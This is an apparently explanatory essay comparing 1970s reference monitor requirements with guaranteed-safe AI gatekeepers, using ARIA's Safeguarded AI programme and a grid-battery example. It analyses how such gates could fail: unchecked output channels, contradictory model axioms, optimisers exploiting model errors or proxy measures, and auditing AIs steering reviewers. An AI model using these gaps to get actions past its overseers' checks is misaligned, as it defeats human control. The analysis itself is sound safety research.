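# Reference Monitor Principles Applied to Guaranteed-Safe AI Gatekeepers

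## The 1972 requirements and the AI gatekeeper

A reference monitor is a computer security concept in which a mechanism checks every attempt by a program to read a file, write to memory or use a device against a list of what that program may do. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, set out the idea and three requirements for the mechanism: it must be tamper-proof, it must run on every attempt, and it must be small enough for people to verify completely. Half a century later, a group of AI researchers proposed guaranteed-safe AI, which uses a similar check. A gatekeeper lets an AI system or its output take effect only when a proof shows that the effects will stay within agreed limits.

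A reference monitor checks a request against a table of permissions, but a gatekeeper has to work out what an action would do to a power grid or a patient. It therefore needs a mathematical model of that part of the world and a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable. If either is wrong, a harmful action can get through with a valid proof. People therefore have to trust both, which may make the trusted part of the system too large to verify.

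### Sharing a computer with a malicious user

In 1972 the Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use the same computers. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) cites estimates from two Air Force commands that less than one percent of the data in their systems was classified. But no general-purpose system on the market could reliably keep an uncleared programmer from reaching the classified data. The Air Force therefore kept separate computers for separate jobs, ran classified work at night with the remote terminals disconnected, and cleared every user of a machine for the most highly classified file on it. The study's panel of specialists from universities, industry and government estimated that these workarounds cost about $100 million a year.

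Earlier defences, such as locked rooms and encrypted lines, were aimed at outsiders and assumed that everyone inside could be trusted. The panel worried about an insider, whom it called the malicious user. He has a legitimate account, and on a system that supports general programming he can write and run any program he likes, including one designed to take over the operating system. The panel chose the term to avoid arguments about motive, since a foreign agent and a disgruntled employee call for the same defence. It also held that the danger depends on what the system lets the user do. Someone who can only query a database has fewer tools than someone with a compiler, but he can still probe for flaws with nonsensical commands or trigger a trap door that an accomplice has planted in the software.

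Testing could not show that a system would withstand such a user. The military already employed "tiger teams" to break into its own machines, and none of the known teams had failed. Anderson pointed out that a failed attack would still have left the system's security unknown. After one penetration exercise, the owners and the manufacturer of a large system spent ten to fifteen person-years making more than 250 changes to it. The panel estimated that a system patched in this way would still have at least one undiscovered flaw, that an attacker would need three person-months or less to find it, and that the whole attack would cost about $8,000.

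### The three requirements and the rule about exemptions

The panel's own approach starts from a table. Each row stands for a subject, meaning a user or a program acting for one, and each column stands for an object, such as a file, a device or another program. Each cell records whether the subject may read, write to or execute the object. Anderson credited the underlying work to Butler Lampson and to Scott Graham and Peter Denning, among others. The reference monitor is the abstract idea of checking every use of an object against such a table. The reference validation mechanism is the hardware and software that do the checking, and the security kernel is the software portion of the monitor and of the controls on access to the system. The requirements apply to the mechanism because it has instructions that someone could alter or count.

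The mechanism must, first, be tamperproof. Anderson thought the reason obvious: if a user can alter the checker, its verdicts are worthless.

The reference monitor must also be always invoked, a property that security engineers now call complete mediation. The study explains this requirement with a rule about exemptions. Designers may suspend the check for some programs, because it is slow or because those programs need to reach everything, but the exempted programs then count as part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamperproof and small enough to verify. For example, an operator who exempts a nightly backup program so that it can copy every file now relies on that program to keep the files secret, so somebody has to examine its code.

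The last requirement is that the mechanism be small enough to analyze and test, with assurance that the analysis and tests are complete. Anderson argued that because this mechanism *is* the security of the system, nobody has grounds for certifying the system as secure without a way to establish that the mechanism works correctly in every case and always runs. In the second volume, Anderson equates the requirement with being capable of proof, and a few pages later speaks of testing, "exhaustively if necessary". The requirement sets no maximum number of instructions. It depends on whether the examination can be finished, so better tools could in principle raise the permissible size.

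Anderson applied the requirements to GCOS III, an operating system for the HIS 635 computer. The hardware had a bounds register that confined each user's program to its own region of memory. But programs had to call the GCOS supervisor for input and output, and most of GCOS ran in a state in which the hardware suspended the bounds check, so the mechanism was not always invoked. If GCOS itself counts as the mechanism, then it and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse or test completely. A number of penetration exercises had already succeeded, so the mechanism was not tamperproof either. Anderson added that all other commercially available systems were open to similar criticism.

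A defender of GCOS can draw the boundary of the mechanism wide enough that nothing escapes the check, but the mechanism then becomes large. Drawing the boundary tightly around the bounds register makes the mechanism tiny but leaves most of the privileged code outside it. A designer can therefore meet either the requirement for complete checking or the requirement for a small mechanism by moving the boundary, but meeting both takes a different operating system.

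The panel thought such a system feasible. Some computers of the time attached a descriptor to each block of code or data, a few words of memory that recorded what a given program could do with the block. On such a machine, the hardware can restrict most of the operating system to the permissions of the user it is serving. The parts that stay privileged are the record of who may use what, the programs that maintain that record, and the functions that manage the descriptors. Anderson expected only this small part of the operating system would need to be shown correct. The panel also wanted the system's builders to start from a formal model of a secure system, prove the model secure, and then demonstrate that the finished system corresponded to it. That model describes rules inside the computer, unlike a gatekeeper's world model, which describes what lies outside.

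The panel deliberately left some protections out of the three requirements. The reference monitor assumes that the system has correctly identified every user at all times, that guards and procedures protect the machines, terminals and storage media, and that the communication lines between users and the computer are secure. It also assumes that the hardware works properly or tolerates its own faults. Anderson admitted that engineers could not yet guarantee fault tolerance, but judged from experience with large shared systems that the problem had little effect on security apart from a few isolated incidents. The three requirements therefore address only the programs running on a machine whose physical surroundings someone else has secured.

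### From a study to a doctrine

The requirements soon spread beyond the Air Force. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 survey of how computer systems protect information included two of them, in slightly different form, among its eight design principles: "complete mediation", or checking every access to every object, and "economy of mechanism", or keeping the design as simple and small as possible. The US Defense Department's 1983 evaluation criteria, known as the Orange Book, required all three for its higher classes. To reach class B3 or the more demanding A1, a vendor had to show that the protected core of the system checked every access, resisted tampering and was small enough to analyse and test. The National Institute of Standards and Technology keeps the requirements, in nearly the words of 1972, as control AC-25 in SP 800-53, its current catalogue of security controls.

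The Orange Book also popularized the term "trusted computing base", which generally means everything whose failure could let a forbidden action through. Calling a component "trusted" means that security depends on it, whether or not it deserves that trust. The small-trusted-base doctrine follows from Anderson's third requirement. It says that the trusted base should be small enough to examine completely, while the rest of the system can be arbitrarily large, clever and unreliable.

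That last clause makes the doctrine attractive for AI. Nobody can examine a large neural network completely, but the doctrine would not require anyone to, as long as the network sits outside the trusted base and a small component stands between it and the world.

### What a guaranteed-safe AI system consists of

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the proposal. Its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, and it groups together research agendas that several of them had published earlier. It starts from a problem close to the panel's complaint about tiger teams. Testers can find examples of unsafe behaviour, but a system may still behave unsafely when they find none. The paper notes that OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months, yet users found ways past its precautions within a day of its release.

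A guaranteed-safe system, on their definition, comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier supplies the guarantee that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The definition sets a condition on each:

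- The specification should encode the level of risk that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The guarantee may be a formal proof, a bound on the probability of harm, or some comparable assurance.
- The world model should cover all future effects that bear on the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate them.

An over-approximation is a model that allows at least every behaviour the real system can show. If a model of a street lets each pedestrian step in any direction at any moment, then a proof that the car hits nobody in the model also holds for the real street, where pedestrians do only some of those things. The paper recommends this especially for modelling people, since an accurate and readable model of human behaviour seems out of reach. The model would give a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier would have to establish safety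 for every one of them. The drawback is caution, because the more behaviours the model allows, the fewer actions anyone can prove safe.

In one of the paper's examples, a laboratory receives requests to synthesise DNA and wants to refuse any that could help to make a pathogen. The specification bounds the risk of harmful use, and the world model has to capture how molecular structure relates to disease. A 1972 mechanism would instead have checked whether the customer was allowed to use the machine, and an administrator could have entered the answer in a table of permissions beforehand.

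Guaranteed-safe AI is a broad family of designs. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to 10, where the proof is concise enough for people to read and check. Ordinary test suites rank near the bottom. They say that strong guarantees need level 8 or above. At level 8, methods can quantify, after a finite run, how much of the space of possible situations remains unexamined. A system can therefore belong to the family without offering anything as firm as a mathematical proof of safety. The comparison with the 1972 requirements is clearest for designs that do offer such a proof.

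### The workflow in ARIA's first thesis

The most detailed early plan for a gatekeeper came from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of high-risk research. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the thesis for ARIA's programme of that name, uses "gatekeeper" loosely for an AI that predicts the consequences of another AI's actions, for the safeguard that checks proofs, or for the whole process of producing a safe system. In all three uses, nothing takes effect until a proof about its consequences has passed a check.

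Developers start with existing frontier models, the most capable general AI systems of the day. They fine-tune several copies, of roughly human-level ability, to help experts describe the system in question. One copy might extract equations from scientific papers, another might fit a model to measurements, and a third might ask stakeholders which risks they would accept. Each proposes changes, which Dalrymple calls patches, to a shared store of world models and specifications. Human reviewers audit every patch. The thesis calls the audited models the "root of trust" for the certification, because the proof assumes they correctly describe what might happen.

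A specification in this store can be quite precise. In Dalrymple's example, the probability that the AI harms anyone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must stay below one in ten thousand. Evaluating that condition requires running the world model twice under the same unknown circumstances, once with the AI in control and once with an idle controller.

Another copy of the frontier model, which may be far more capable than any human, then searches for a proof. Meanwhile a training process reshapes the AI that is to do the actual work, so that such a proof becomes easier to find. The statement to prove has this form:

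$$\forall C \in I:\quad P(\text{trajectory is unsafe} \mid \text{AI system}, C) \le p$$

Here $I$ is the family of plausible starting conditions for the deployment, $C$ is any one of them, a trajectory is the course of events that follows, and $p$ is the risk that the stakeholders have accepted. The requirement applies to all $C$, whereas testing samples only some conditions. The search produces a proof certificate, a finite object that a simple program, the checker, can confirm without repeating the search. If the checker is sound, it will reject a wrong certificate, so the prover's error only wastes time. This applies the small-trusted-base doctrine to proof, although the verdict also depends on parts other than the checker. If the checker accepts the certificate, the operators deploy the system.

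### One proof before deployment, or a check before each action

In that workflow, the gatekeeper approves the AI once, before deployment. The proof covers everything the AI might do under the modelled conditions, and the AI then acts without further approval. A reference validation mechanism instead checks every access, and it needs no prior knowledge of the program requesting access.

Dalrymple also describes a version closer to the 1972 pattern, called the black-box simplex architecture. It pairs the capable but unproven controller with a simple backup controller that can return the system to a safe state. Before each action by the main controller, a verifier must certify that the backup would very likely still be able to recover afterward. If the certification fails or runs out of time, the backup takes over. This is safe because the verifier certified at the previous step that the backup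 could very likely recover from the current state. Since each approved action preserves this ability to recover, the safety of the whole run follows by induction. The verifier must finish within the time between two actions, which limits how elaborate its world model can be.

Dalrymple and colleagues count both arrangements as guaranteed-safe AI and describe settings in between. Operators can deploy a system for a fixed period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. Shorter periods leave less to prove at each verification.

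What "always invoked" means depends on whether the verifier checks every action or the AI is proved safe once, before deployment. If the verifier checks every action, the requirement carries over directly, and no action that matters may reach the world without passing through the verifier. If there is only a single proof, Anderson's exemption rule applies instead. An AI that runs without further checks is an exempted program, so it belongs to the trusted base. It must then be tamperproof, which means at least that the deployed software stays identical to the system in the proof. Dalrymple's stretch goals include a way to turn a verified network into an executable package with high assurance that it computes exactly the verified function. The AI must also be small enough to verify, and training for verifiability is in effect an attempt to bring a neural network within that limit. A one-time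 proof is still a legitimate way to meet the 1972 requirements, but it gives up the doctrine's main convenience, that the untrusted program could be anything at all.

Even the one-time version includes some checking after deployment. Dalrymple recommends monitors that compare incoming data with the world model and raise an alarm when the two diverge. Dalrymple and colleagues would then have the system hand control to a trustworthy backup, since switching off the controller of a moving car, for example, would itself be dangerous. The monitors guard against the world no longer matching the model, a failure that a table of permissions does not have.

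### What became of the programme

Dalrymple had two aims in his first thesis. The technical aim was to demonstrate a gatekeeper in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials, where it would outperform existing operations. The larger, political aim was a worldwide scientific consensus that developers could use frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. He argued that the major players would have reason to agree to follow this path if it led to adequate protection against rogue AI in under fifteen years and yielded more than five percent of the economic value of unconstrained AI in the meantime.

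ARIA set aside £18 million for a single non-profit organisation to develop the machine-learning models that would write world models, search for proofs and train verifiable controllers. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple said that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the abilities the money was meant to buy would probably arrive without it. He had come to think it more likely than not that no applicant would win, and the agency stopped the selection. He suggested a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure as a first demonstration for the remaining work. A firewall checks traffic against rules, so it has more in common with a security kernel than with a gatekeeper that reasons about consequences.

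Nora Ammann, who succeeded him as programme director, rewrote the thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. In it, she moves the £18 million to tools for modelling and proof, confirms that the original machine-learning area is cancelled, and judges that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. By early December 2026, ARIA was using its *Safeguarded AI* page to invite teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its key properties, under stated assumptions about the attacker, and to submit each system to a separate red team. The whole programme has £59 million in funding and is due to end in 2027.

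ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area because it expected the capabilities to arrive anyway, and the doubts about a consensus concern governments and companies more than proofs, so neither settles whether a gatekeeper could work. Parts of the design survive in the new thesis, where one possible application combines a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for the behaviour of the three together. But the programme no longer aims to run the demonstration that would have tested the full gatekeeper workflow. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to understand and audit with care.

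## What a gatekeeper's verdict depends on

An AI might manage a large battery on an electricity grid by proposing an order every five minutes to charge or discharge it at some number of megawatts. Dalrymple's first thesis for ARIA lists this kind of work, real-time power dispatch with energy storage, among the possible applications. A bad order could overheat the cells and start a fire, or drain the battery just before the grid needs it.

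The battery's operators can use Anderson's rule about exemptions to work out what they have to trust when a gatekeeper checks these orders. Any part between the AI's proposal and the current in the cables belongs to the trusted base if an error in it could let a harmful order through.

### The route of an order

The gatekeeper must check every order the AI sends. If the power electronics also accept commands through a maintenance port, and the AI can reach that port, the check is not always invoked. Outputs that nobody thinks of as orders can also affect the grid. For example, the AI might publish a price forecast that another company's trading program acts on. Dalrymple and colleagues contrast older proposals for "boxing" an AI, which limited the types of channel it could use, with their own design, in which the verifier must approve any output. Somebody must therefore identify every output,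 and missing one is an error that lets actions through unchecked.

Next, a program translates the order into the terms of the proof. Suppose the gate's software treats discharging as positive and the battery's controller treats charging as positive. The checker would then confirm that a full battery can safely discharge at 40 megawatts, but the controller would charge it at 40 megawatts. The translation code is therefore part of the trusted base, even though it may be only a few dozen lines long.

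The proof also depends on the battery's starting state. Sensors measure temperature, voltage and current, but they don't directly measure charge level, so a program called a state estimator infers it. If the estimate is 60 percent and the true level is 97 percent, a valid proof can permit an order that overcharges the cells. The designers can reduce this dependence on the estimate by making the proof cover every charge level in a range, such as 50 to 70 percent. Critics of guaranteed-safe AI often object that nobody can measure a real system's starting conditions completely. A proof that covers a range doesn't require complete measurement, but it leads the gatekeeper to refuse more orders, and somebody still has to vouch that the true level is within the range.

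An approved order can become harmful if it reaches the controller ten minutes late, so it needs an expiry time that the controller must enforce. Anderson assumed that the hardware running all of this would work. Dalrymple and colleagues do not, because attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the underlying hardware. They cite a proposal by two of their own group, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, to build upward from simple sensors, actuators and processors, each with its own proof and a protocol guaranteed to reveal tampering.

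### Prover, certificate and checker

If a prover fails to produce a proof, the battery falls back on some default. That default has to be trustworthy too, because even an idle battery can contribute to a blackout if the grid is short of power. When the AI can prove several orders safe, it still chooses among them. Some supporters of the approach would remove this choice by demanding a second proof, that the proposed solution is the only one that meets the specification. The AI could then only give the answer or withhold it. For the battery, that would require a specification complete enough to single out one best order every five minutes.

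A certificate is only data, and a forged one should fail. But a valid certificate must also concern this order, this battery and the current version of the model. A proof about the battery as it was two years ago may be flawless but no longer relevant. Ammann's 2026 thesis lists as unsolved the related problem of giving people who did not produce a proof good reason to believe that it pertains to the system in front of them. Software can carry a digital fingerprint that ties it to a proof, but a rack of cells cannot. Critics have concluded that proofs about physical machines will need to be accompanied by continual physical inspection.

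The checker stays in the trusted base, because a checker that accepts a false certificate lets the order through. But it can be small. Dalrymple and colleagues put it at a few hundred lines of human-written code, a figure that can be compared with later measurements of real checkers. Even a correct checker guarantees a theorem only relative to its axioms. Ammann's thesis describes stored theorems as true "modulo the proof checker and its axioms", and if the designers write the world model as a list of assertions, those assertions are among the axioms. Suppose one contributor's patch gives the battery's capacity as 100 megawatt-hours and another's as 98. In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so a prover could derive from these two lines that any order is safe, and a correct checker would accept the derivation. Designers can avoid this by writing the model as a program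 or a mathematical construction, which may be wrong about the battery but cannot contradict itself in this way.

Dalrymple's first thesis also allows a weaker kind of certificate, the record of a randomised computation. The checker confirms that the random numbers came from a verifiable public source and that the program followed the prescribed steps. If the method is correct only in the limit of unlimited running time, these checks do not prove the bound, which remains an estimate. The trusted base then also includes the source of random numbers and the argument that the estimate is close enough.

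### The two large parts

The gatekeeper can let a harmful order through if its world model leaves out something that can happen, such as a cooling pump failing in a heatwave. A model that over-approximates what can happen avoids this but causes extra refusals. With such a model, the designers can assume that no cell warms by more than three degrees in five minutes, which is much easier to defend than a prediction of each cell's temperature.

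Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety they would give if they worked. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1. At level 3, human experts have audited every part of a causal model, and at level 4 the model carries a proof that it soundly simplifies the laws of physics. Level 5 has no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. "No order exceeds 50 megawatts" is such a specification, and a mechanism from 1972 could have enforced it, but it doesn't address fires. If the specification mentions fire, the gate needs a model of what causes fires that covers the cooling system, the weather, the neighbouring equipment and the maintenance crew.

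How large this makes the model is uncertain, and the relevant comparison may be with the AI itself. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that the rules of chess are far simpler than a program that plays chess well. A world model could likewise be much easier to read than the AI that acts in the world. If so, trusting the model instead of the AI is a gain even if the model is big. They call this an empirical question whose answer may differ between fields. The grid battery is probably a favourable case because engineers already have equations for cells and power lines, though they have no comparable ones for the other traders on the market.

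The first thesis calls for a modelling language that people can read, because humans must audit this "root of trust". It also argues against fixing in advance what kinds of things a model may contain, quoting the AI researcher Richard Sutton, who calls the complexity of the outside world "endless". These aims are in tension, and the thesis proposed to resolve it by having AI draft the models for the human auditors. By 2026 the programme was also funding tools that look for hidden assumptions and direct auditors to where their attention is most needed, which could let a small team audit the work of a much larger fleet of AI agents. Such tools could help a great deal, but an AI that chooses what the auditors look at can also make them miss an error. Unless the auditors can independently check its choices, that AI is also part of the trusted base under Anderson's rule.

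The verdict depends on the specification as much as on the model. If the specification limits temperatures and line loads but omits the reserve that a hospital relies on, the gate can pass an order that empties the battery before a power cut. The specification may also measure a harm only through a stand-in. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a stand-in which tracks harm well in normal conditions can stop tracking it once a system optimises against the stand-in, which is known as Goodhart's law. Suppose the specification measures fire risk by the battery's average temperature. An AI that maximises revenue may, without any hostile intent, find a profitable pattern of orders that keeps the average low while one module gets dangerously hot.

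Critics with a background in software verification raise a harder case, in which a sequence of ordinary messages triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's server. Similarly, a harmless-looking charging pattern on a grid might set off a fault in the protection equipment of a nearby wind farm. To rule this out, the model would have to include that equipment and its bug. A very inclusive model could allow for the wind farm disconnecting at any moment, but the gate would then have to prove each order safe even if that happened.

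Some specifications are easier to write. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers routinely write them for automatic controllers, and that safety is often easier to state for a whole system than for its components. For example, it is possible to define a car hitting a pedestrian, although nobody can formally define recognising one correctly. The battery's temperature and voltage limits are also a familiar kind of specification. Specifications get harder to write as the list of harms becomes more open-ended. One proposed remedy is to have neural networks interpret human concepts inside the specification, but this would add those networks to the trusted base.

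### An error budget

These dependencies can be added up. Suppose an order does harm. Then at least one of the following has happened:

- The order bypassed the gate, or somebody altered the gate (*B*). Errors in translating or delivering the order count here too.
- The checker accepted a false certificate (*C*).
- The battery or the grid did something that the model does not allow (*M*). A wrong estimate of the starting state counts as a case of this.
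- The specification omits the harm in question (*S*).
- Everything worked as designed, and the harm falls within the small risk that the proof permits.

The proof limits the probability of the last case to some figure *p*. A basic rule of probability, the union bound, then says that the chance of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. The rule holds even when the events are related to each other. It gives

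$$P(\text{harm}) \le p + P(M) + P(S) + P(C) + P(B).$$

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simpler version of the same idea in a footnote. If a proof shows that a system meets its specification in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, then the system meets the specification in reality for $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. The battery receives 288 orders a day. If the model had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each order, the guarantee would hold for a day with probability 99.97 percent, but for a year with probability of only about 90 percent.

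Illustrative figures for one month of operation can show which part of the budget matters, though nobody has measured them for a real gatekeeper. Suppose the proved bound is $10^{-4}$, the figure in Dalrymple's sample specification. Suppose also that the chance that reality falls outside the model is $10^{-2}$, the chance of an omitted harm is $10^{-3}$, the chance of a bypass is $10^{-5}$, and the chance of a checker error is $10^{-6}$.

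| Change to the design | Upper bound on the chance of harm |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1111% |
| A perfect checker | 1.1110% |
| A proved bound ten times lower | 1.1021% |
| Half the model error | 0.6111% |

With these figures, perfecting the checker lowers the bound by about one part in eleven thousand, and making the proof ten times more rigorous lowers it by less than one percent. Halving the model error lowers it by almost half. These results depend on the assumed figures, and a gate with an excellent model and an unreliable checker would benefit more from a better checker. But model error is also the hardest figure to establish. Mathematics supplies *p* and can help justify trust in the checker. Proving a value for $P(M)$ would require a second model of how reality departs from the first, and that model could also be wrong.

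The same arithmetic applies to the claims that supporters hope to make. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, Ben Goldhaber, a co-author of the 2024 framework, used power infrastructure as an example. He suggested that the approach could support statements such as a one-in-a-million chance that an AI's plans would leave their specification. That figure would be *p*, so the people who live next to the battery would have a one-in-a-million assurance only if the other four terms were comparably small.

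The sum is an upper limit, and the real danger may be well below it because a wrong model usually does no damage. If only one model error in a hundred led to harm, model error would add no more than the proved bound does. However, the AI chooses the orders, and it may choose exactly those that look excellent only because the model is wrong about them. One critic argued that design rules for bridges work because engineers want bridges to stand, and that someone who wanted a bridge to fall could probably find a design that obeyed every rule. The chance of model error therefore has to hold for the orders that a capable optimiser selects, which may expose the model's errors much more than the orders human operators gave in the past.

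Designers can also account for some of the model error in the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that the strength of the guarantee reflects the reliability of the model. Suppose engineers give 99 percent credence to one theory of how the cells heat up and 1 percent to another. An order that is safe under the first theory but certain to start a fire under the second has a risk of at least 1 percent, so a sound proof cannot bound the risk at $10^{-4}$. The gate must refuse the order and look for one that is safe under both theories. This makes the risk budget more accurate, but the operator earns less from the battery. The risk from theories that nobody put into the model remains in $P(M)$.

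### Whether the world model counts as policy

A defender of the gatekeeper can object that its world model and specification are data the mechanism uses, so their size shouldn't count towards the size of the mechanism. In 1972 the list of authorisations was also data, and nobody counted its length when requiring the mechanism to be small, even though an installation might have thousands of users and files. If a clerk entered the wrong permission, secrets could leak even though the reference validation mechanism had worked correctly. Similarly, engineers can replace the model of one battery with the model of another without changing the checker. On this view, the mechanism is the checker and the code around it, which may well be small enough to verify.

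The argument seems right for part of the specification. When the stakeholders decide to accept a risk of one in ten thousand, their decision makes that the accepted level. An access list works the same way. If the officer responsible for a file adds Smith to the list, Smith is authorised. The entry may be unwise, but it cannot be false, because there is no separate fact about whether Smith is authorised.

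A world model can be false. For example, engineers may enter three degrees as the most a battery cell can warm in five minutes when it can actually warm by eight. Someone has to run experiments to find out, because neither an authority's decision nor a careful reading of the model can establish whether it matches the battery. The specification is partly a matter of decision, since people choose its threshold, but they can be mistaken in claiming that a certain formula captures "overheating."

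Anderson kept the record of authorisations among the few privileged parts of the operating system. By analogy, the gatekeeper's store of models needs protection, as does the process by which AI systems and human reviewers change it.

Anderson assumed, among other things, that the hardware worked, and he had some experience to support this. A defender could also take the world model for granted, but nobody has comparable experience with gatekeepers' world models, which account for nine-tenths of the risk in the illustrative budget. Adding this assumption would be consistent, and it would let a small checker satisfy the wording of the third requirement, though not the small-trusted-base doctrine.

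### The dispute over what people can model

Much of the criticism of guaranteed-safe AI is about whether anyone can write an adequate model for the cases that matter. Critics say that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that engineers who use formal verification today mostly prove properties of software and circuits, not that a vehicle will avoid a crash or that a spacecraft will land. The DNA example from the 2024 framework has drawn particular scepticism. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that it requires "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He said that about 40 percent of the RNA in humans is still unknown and that a useful model would also need quantum chemistry.

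Supporters answer that the gate does not have to predict an illness. It might establish that a virus cannot infect people by showing that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. Because this test over-approximates the danger, it would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies. Others would avoid prediction altogether by having a biosafety board list the permitted sequences and the gate check each request against the list. That design looks workable, but it is a reference monitor with an access list. The board's judgement that a sequence is safe replaces the world model, and it can still be wrong.

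Dalrymple and colleagues also reply to the general objection that the world is too complex to model. One of their arguments is that an AI could seize control only by carrying out complicated plans reliably, so if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible too. This is only partly reassuring, because the AI's model may exist only in the weights of a neural network, where no human can audit it. The gate's model must also cover every plan the AI might propose, whereas the AI needs to predict the results of only one successful plan.

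Their other, stronger argument is that every strategy for making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and building a world model at least requires writing them down. An operator who relies on tests assumes, often without saying so, that next year's conditions will resemble those in the tests. An engineer can dispute a written assumption about cooling pumps. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Ammann added that the model should be conceptually separate from the AI it helps to judge, so that it can serve as a fixed reference for both the specification and the proof. All this makes model error less likely if people with the right knowledge read the assumptions, but it does not help with anything nobody thought to write down.

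The guarantee in these designs holds only while the world stays within the model, and the run-time monitors test whether it does. Another complaint, that the monitors would be pointless if the guarantee were real, therefore seems to misread the guarantee. The complaint does show how much the word "guaranteed" can mislead, and even some people who work on the approach have called it a misnomer.

The two sides agree more about narrow applications than about the larger ambition. Dalrymple wanted early demonstrations in fields that scientists already understand in principle, where small differences in starting conditions do not ruin the forecast and the main difficulty is the number of components. Ammann has not presented the approach as a cure for every AI risk. The grid battery fits Dalrymple's criteria. Critics reply that advocates use such closed, well-understood systems to show that the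 approach is feasible, then use the danger of very capable general AI to show that it is important. This objection fairly describes the gap, because a good battery gate would be valuable but would provide little evidence about whether anyone could write a specification for an AI that talks to people all day.

### Gates that learn their own model

If people cannot write the world model, perhaps the gate can learn it from data. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, works out what such a gate could guarantee. The gate starts with a set of candidate theories about the world and gives each a prior weight. As data arrive, the weights shift toward the theories that predicted the data well. The paper assumes that one theory, written $i^*$, is true, but its identity is not given to the gate.

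The bound rests on a fact about these weights. When the data really come from $i^*$, the inverse of its weight does not tend to grow, and a quantity that does not tend to grow seldom climbs to many times its starting value. So for any small number $\delta$ that the designers choose, the probability is at least $1-\delta$ that the weight of the true theory never falls below $\delta$ times its prior weight $P(i^*)$, however long the gate runs. The gate can therefore limit the real risk without knowing which theory is true, by taking the worst case:

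$$P(\text{harm}) \le \sup_i \frac{P(i \mid \text{data})\; P(\text{harm} \mid i, \text{data})}{\delta\, P(i^*)}$$

The symbol $\sup_i$ means the largest value over all the theories. A theory counts for more if it fits the data or if it predicts a high risk, so an unlikely theory that predicts disaster can still block an order.

For the battery, suppose that the true theory had a prior weight of 0.1 and that the designers choose $\delta = 0.01$. To keep the risk of an order below $10^{-4}$, the gate must refuse it whenever any theory's weight multiplied by its predicted risk exceeds $10^{-7}$. A theory with a weight of $10^{-3}$ is then enough to block any order to which it assigns a risk above $10^{-4}$. The guarantee can also fail with probability up to 0.01, which is as large as the model error in the earlier budget. Reducing $\delta$ to $10^{-4}$ lowers the refusal threshold a hundredfold,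 to $10^{-9}$. The calculation also assumes that the true theory is among the candidates and that the designers know its prior weight.

The gate also has to compute the weights. Dalrymple and colleagues note that exact Bayesian inference is usually intractable, and propose neural networks that approximate it more closely with more computation. This puts a large neural network inside the trusted base, which the small-trusted-base doctrine was supposed to prevent. The checker catches a prover's errors, but no certificate comes with the network's estimate, so if the network underestimates a risk, the harmful order goes through.

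Bengio's later work on what he calls Scientist AI tries to make that network trustworthy. Its core is a predictor that estimates the probability of events and has no goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) adds a guardrail that withholds an output if, by the predictor's estimates, it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount compared with giving no output. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of an event's probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. If the risk is one in ten thousand when the battery stands idle and two in ten thousand under the proposed order, the log-odds rise by about 0.69, so a threshold of 0.5 would stop the order and a threshold of 1 would allow it. The paper recognises that abstaining can also be risky and says that a gate on actions needs a conservative fallback.

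The safety theorems in that paper limit the probability that training produces a predictor whose guarded use raises the odds of harm beyond a system-wide limit. They replace examination of the finished network with an argument about how it was trained. Anderson's third requirement, however, is that the mechanism itself be analyzed and tested. An argument about training might give good reason for confidence, but people would also have to verify the training process and the assumptions behind the theorems. *AI Safety* (2026) proposes consulting the predictor before any consequential action, such as installing a software patch, and adding independent verification and operational controls that do not all share the predictor's weaknesses.

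*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) asks why anyone would use an untrusted system if its guardrail must be just as intelligent. One possible answer is that a predictor without goals may be poor at getting things done, so the agent is still useful. A proof checker largely avoids this problem because confirming a proof is much easier than finding one, so the checker can be far less capable than the prover. A learned gate, however, has to forecast the consequences of each order itself, and an agent as capable as the gate may be searching for orders that the gate misjudges.

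## What theorems say a gate can and cannot enforce

Even with a perfect world model and a bug-free checker, the battery's gate would have limits, because it watches a single run of events as it unfolds, and because no algorithm can answer every question about what a program will do. Computer scientists worked out the basic limits for security monitors between 2000 and 2006, and several works from 2026 extend them to gates around AI agents.

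### What a monitor can see

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers all mechanisms that watch a program's steps and stop the program when its next step would break a policy, including security kernels, reference monitors and firewalls. These mechanisms have information about what the program has done so far, but not about what it will do later or would have done with other inputs.

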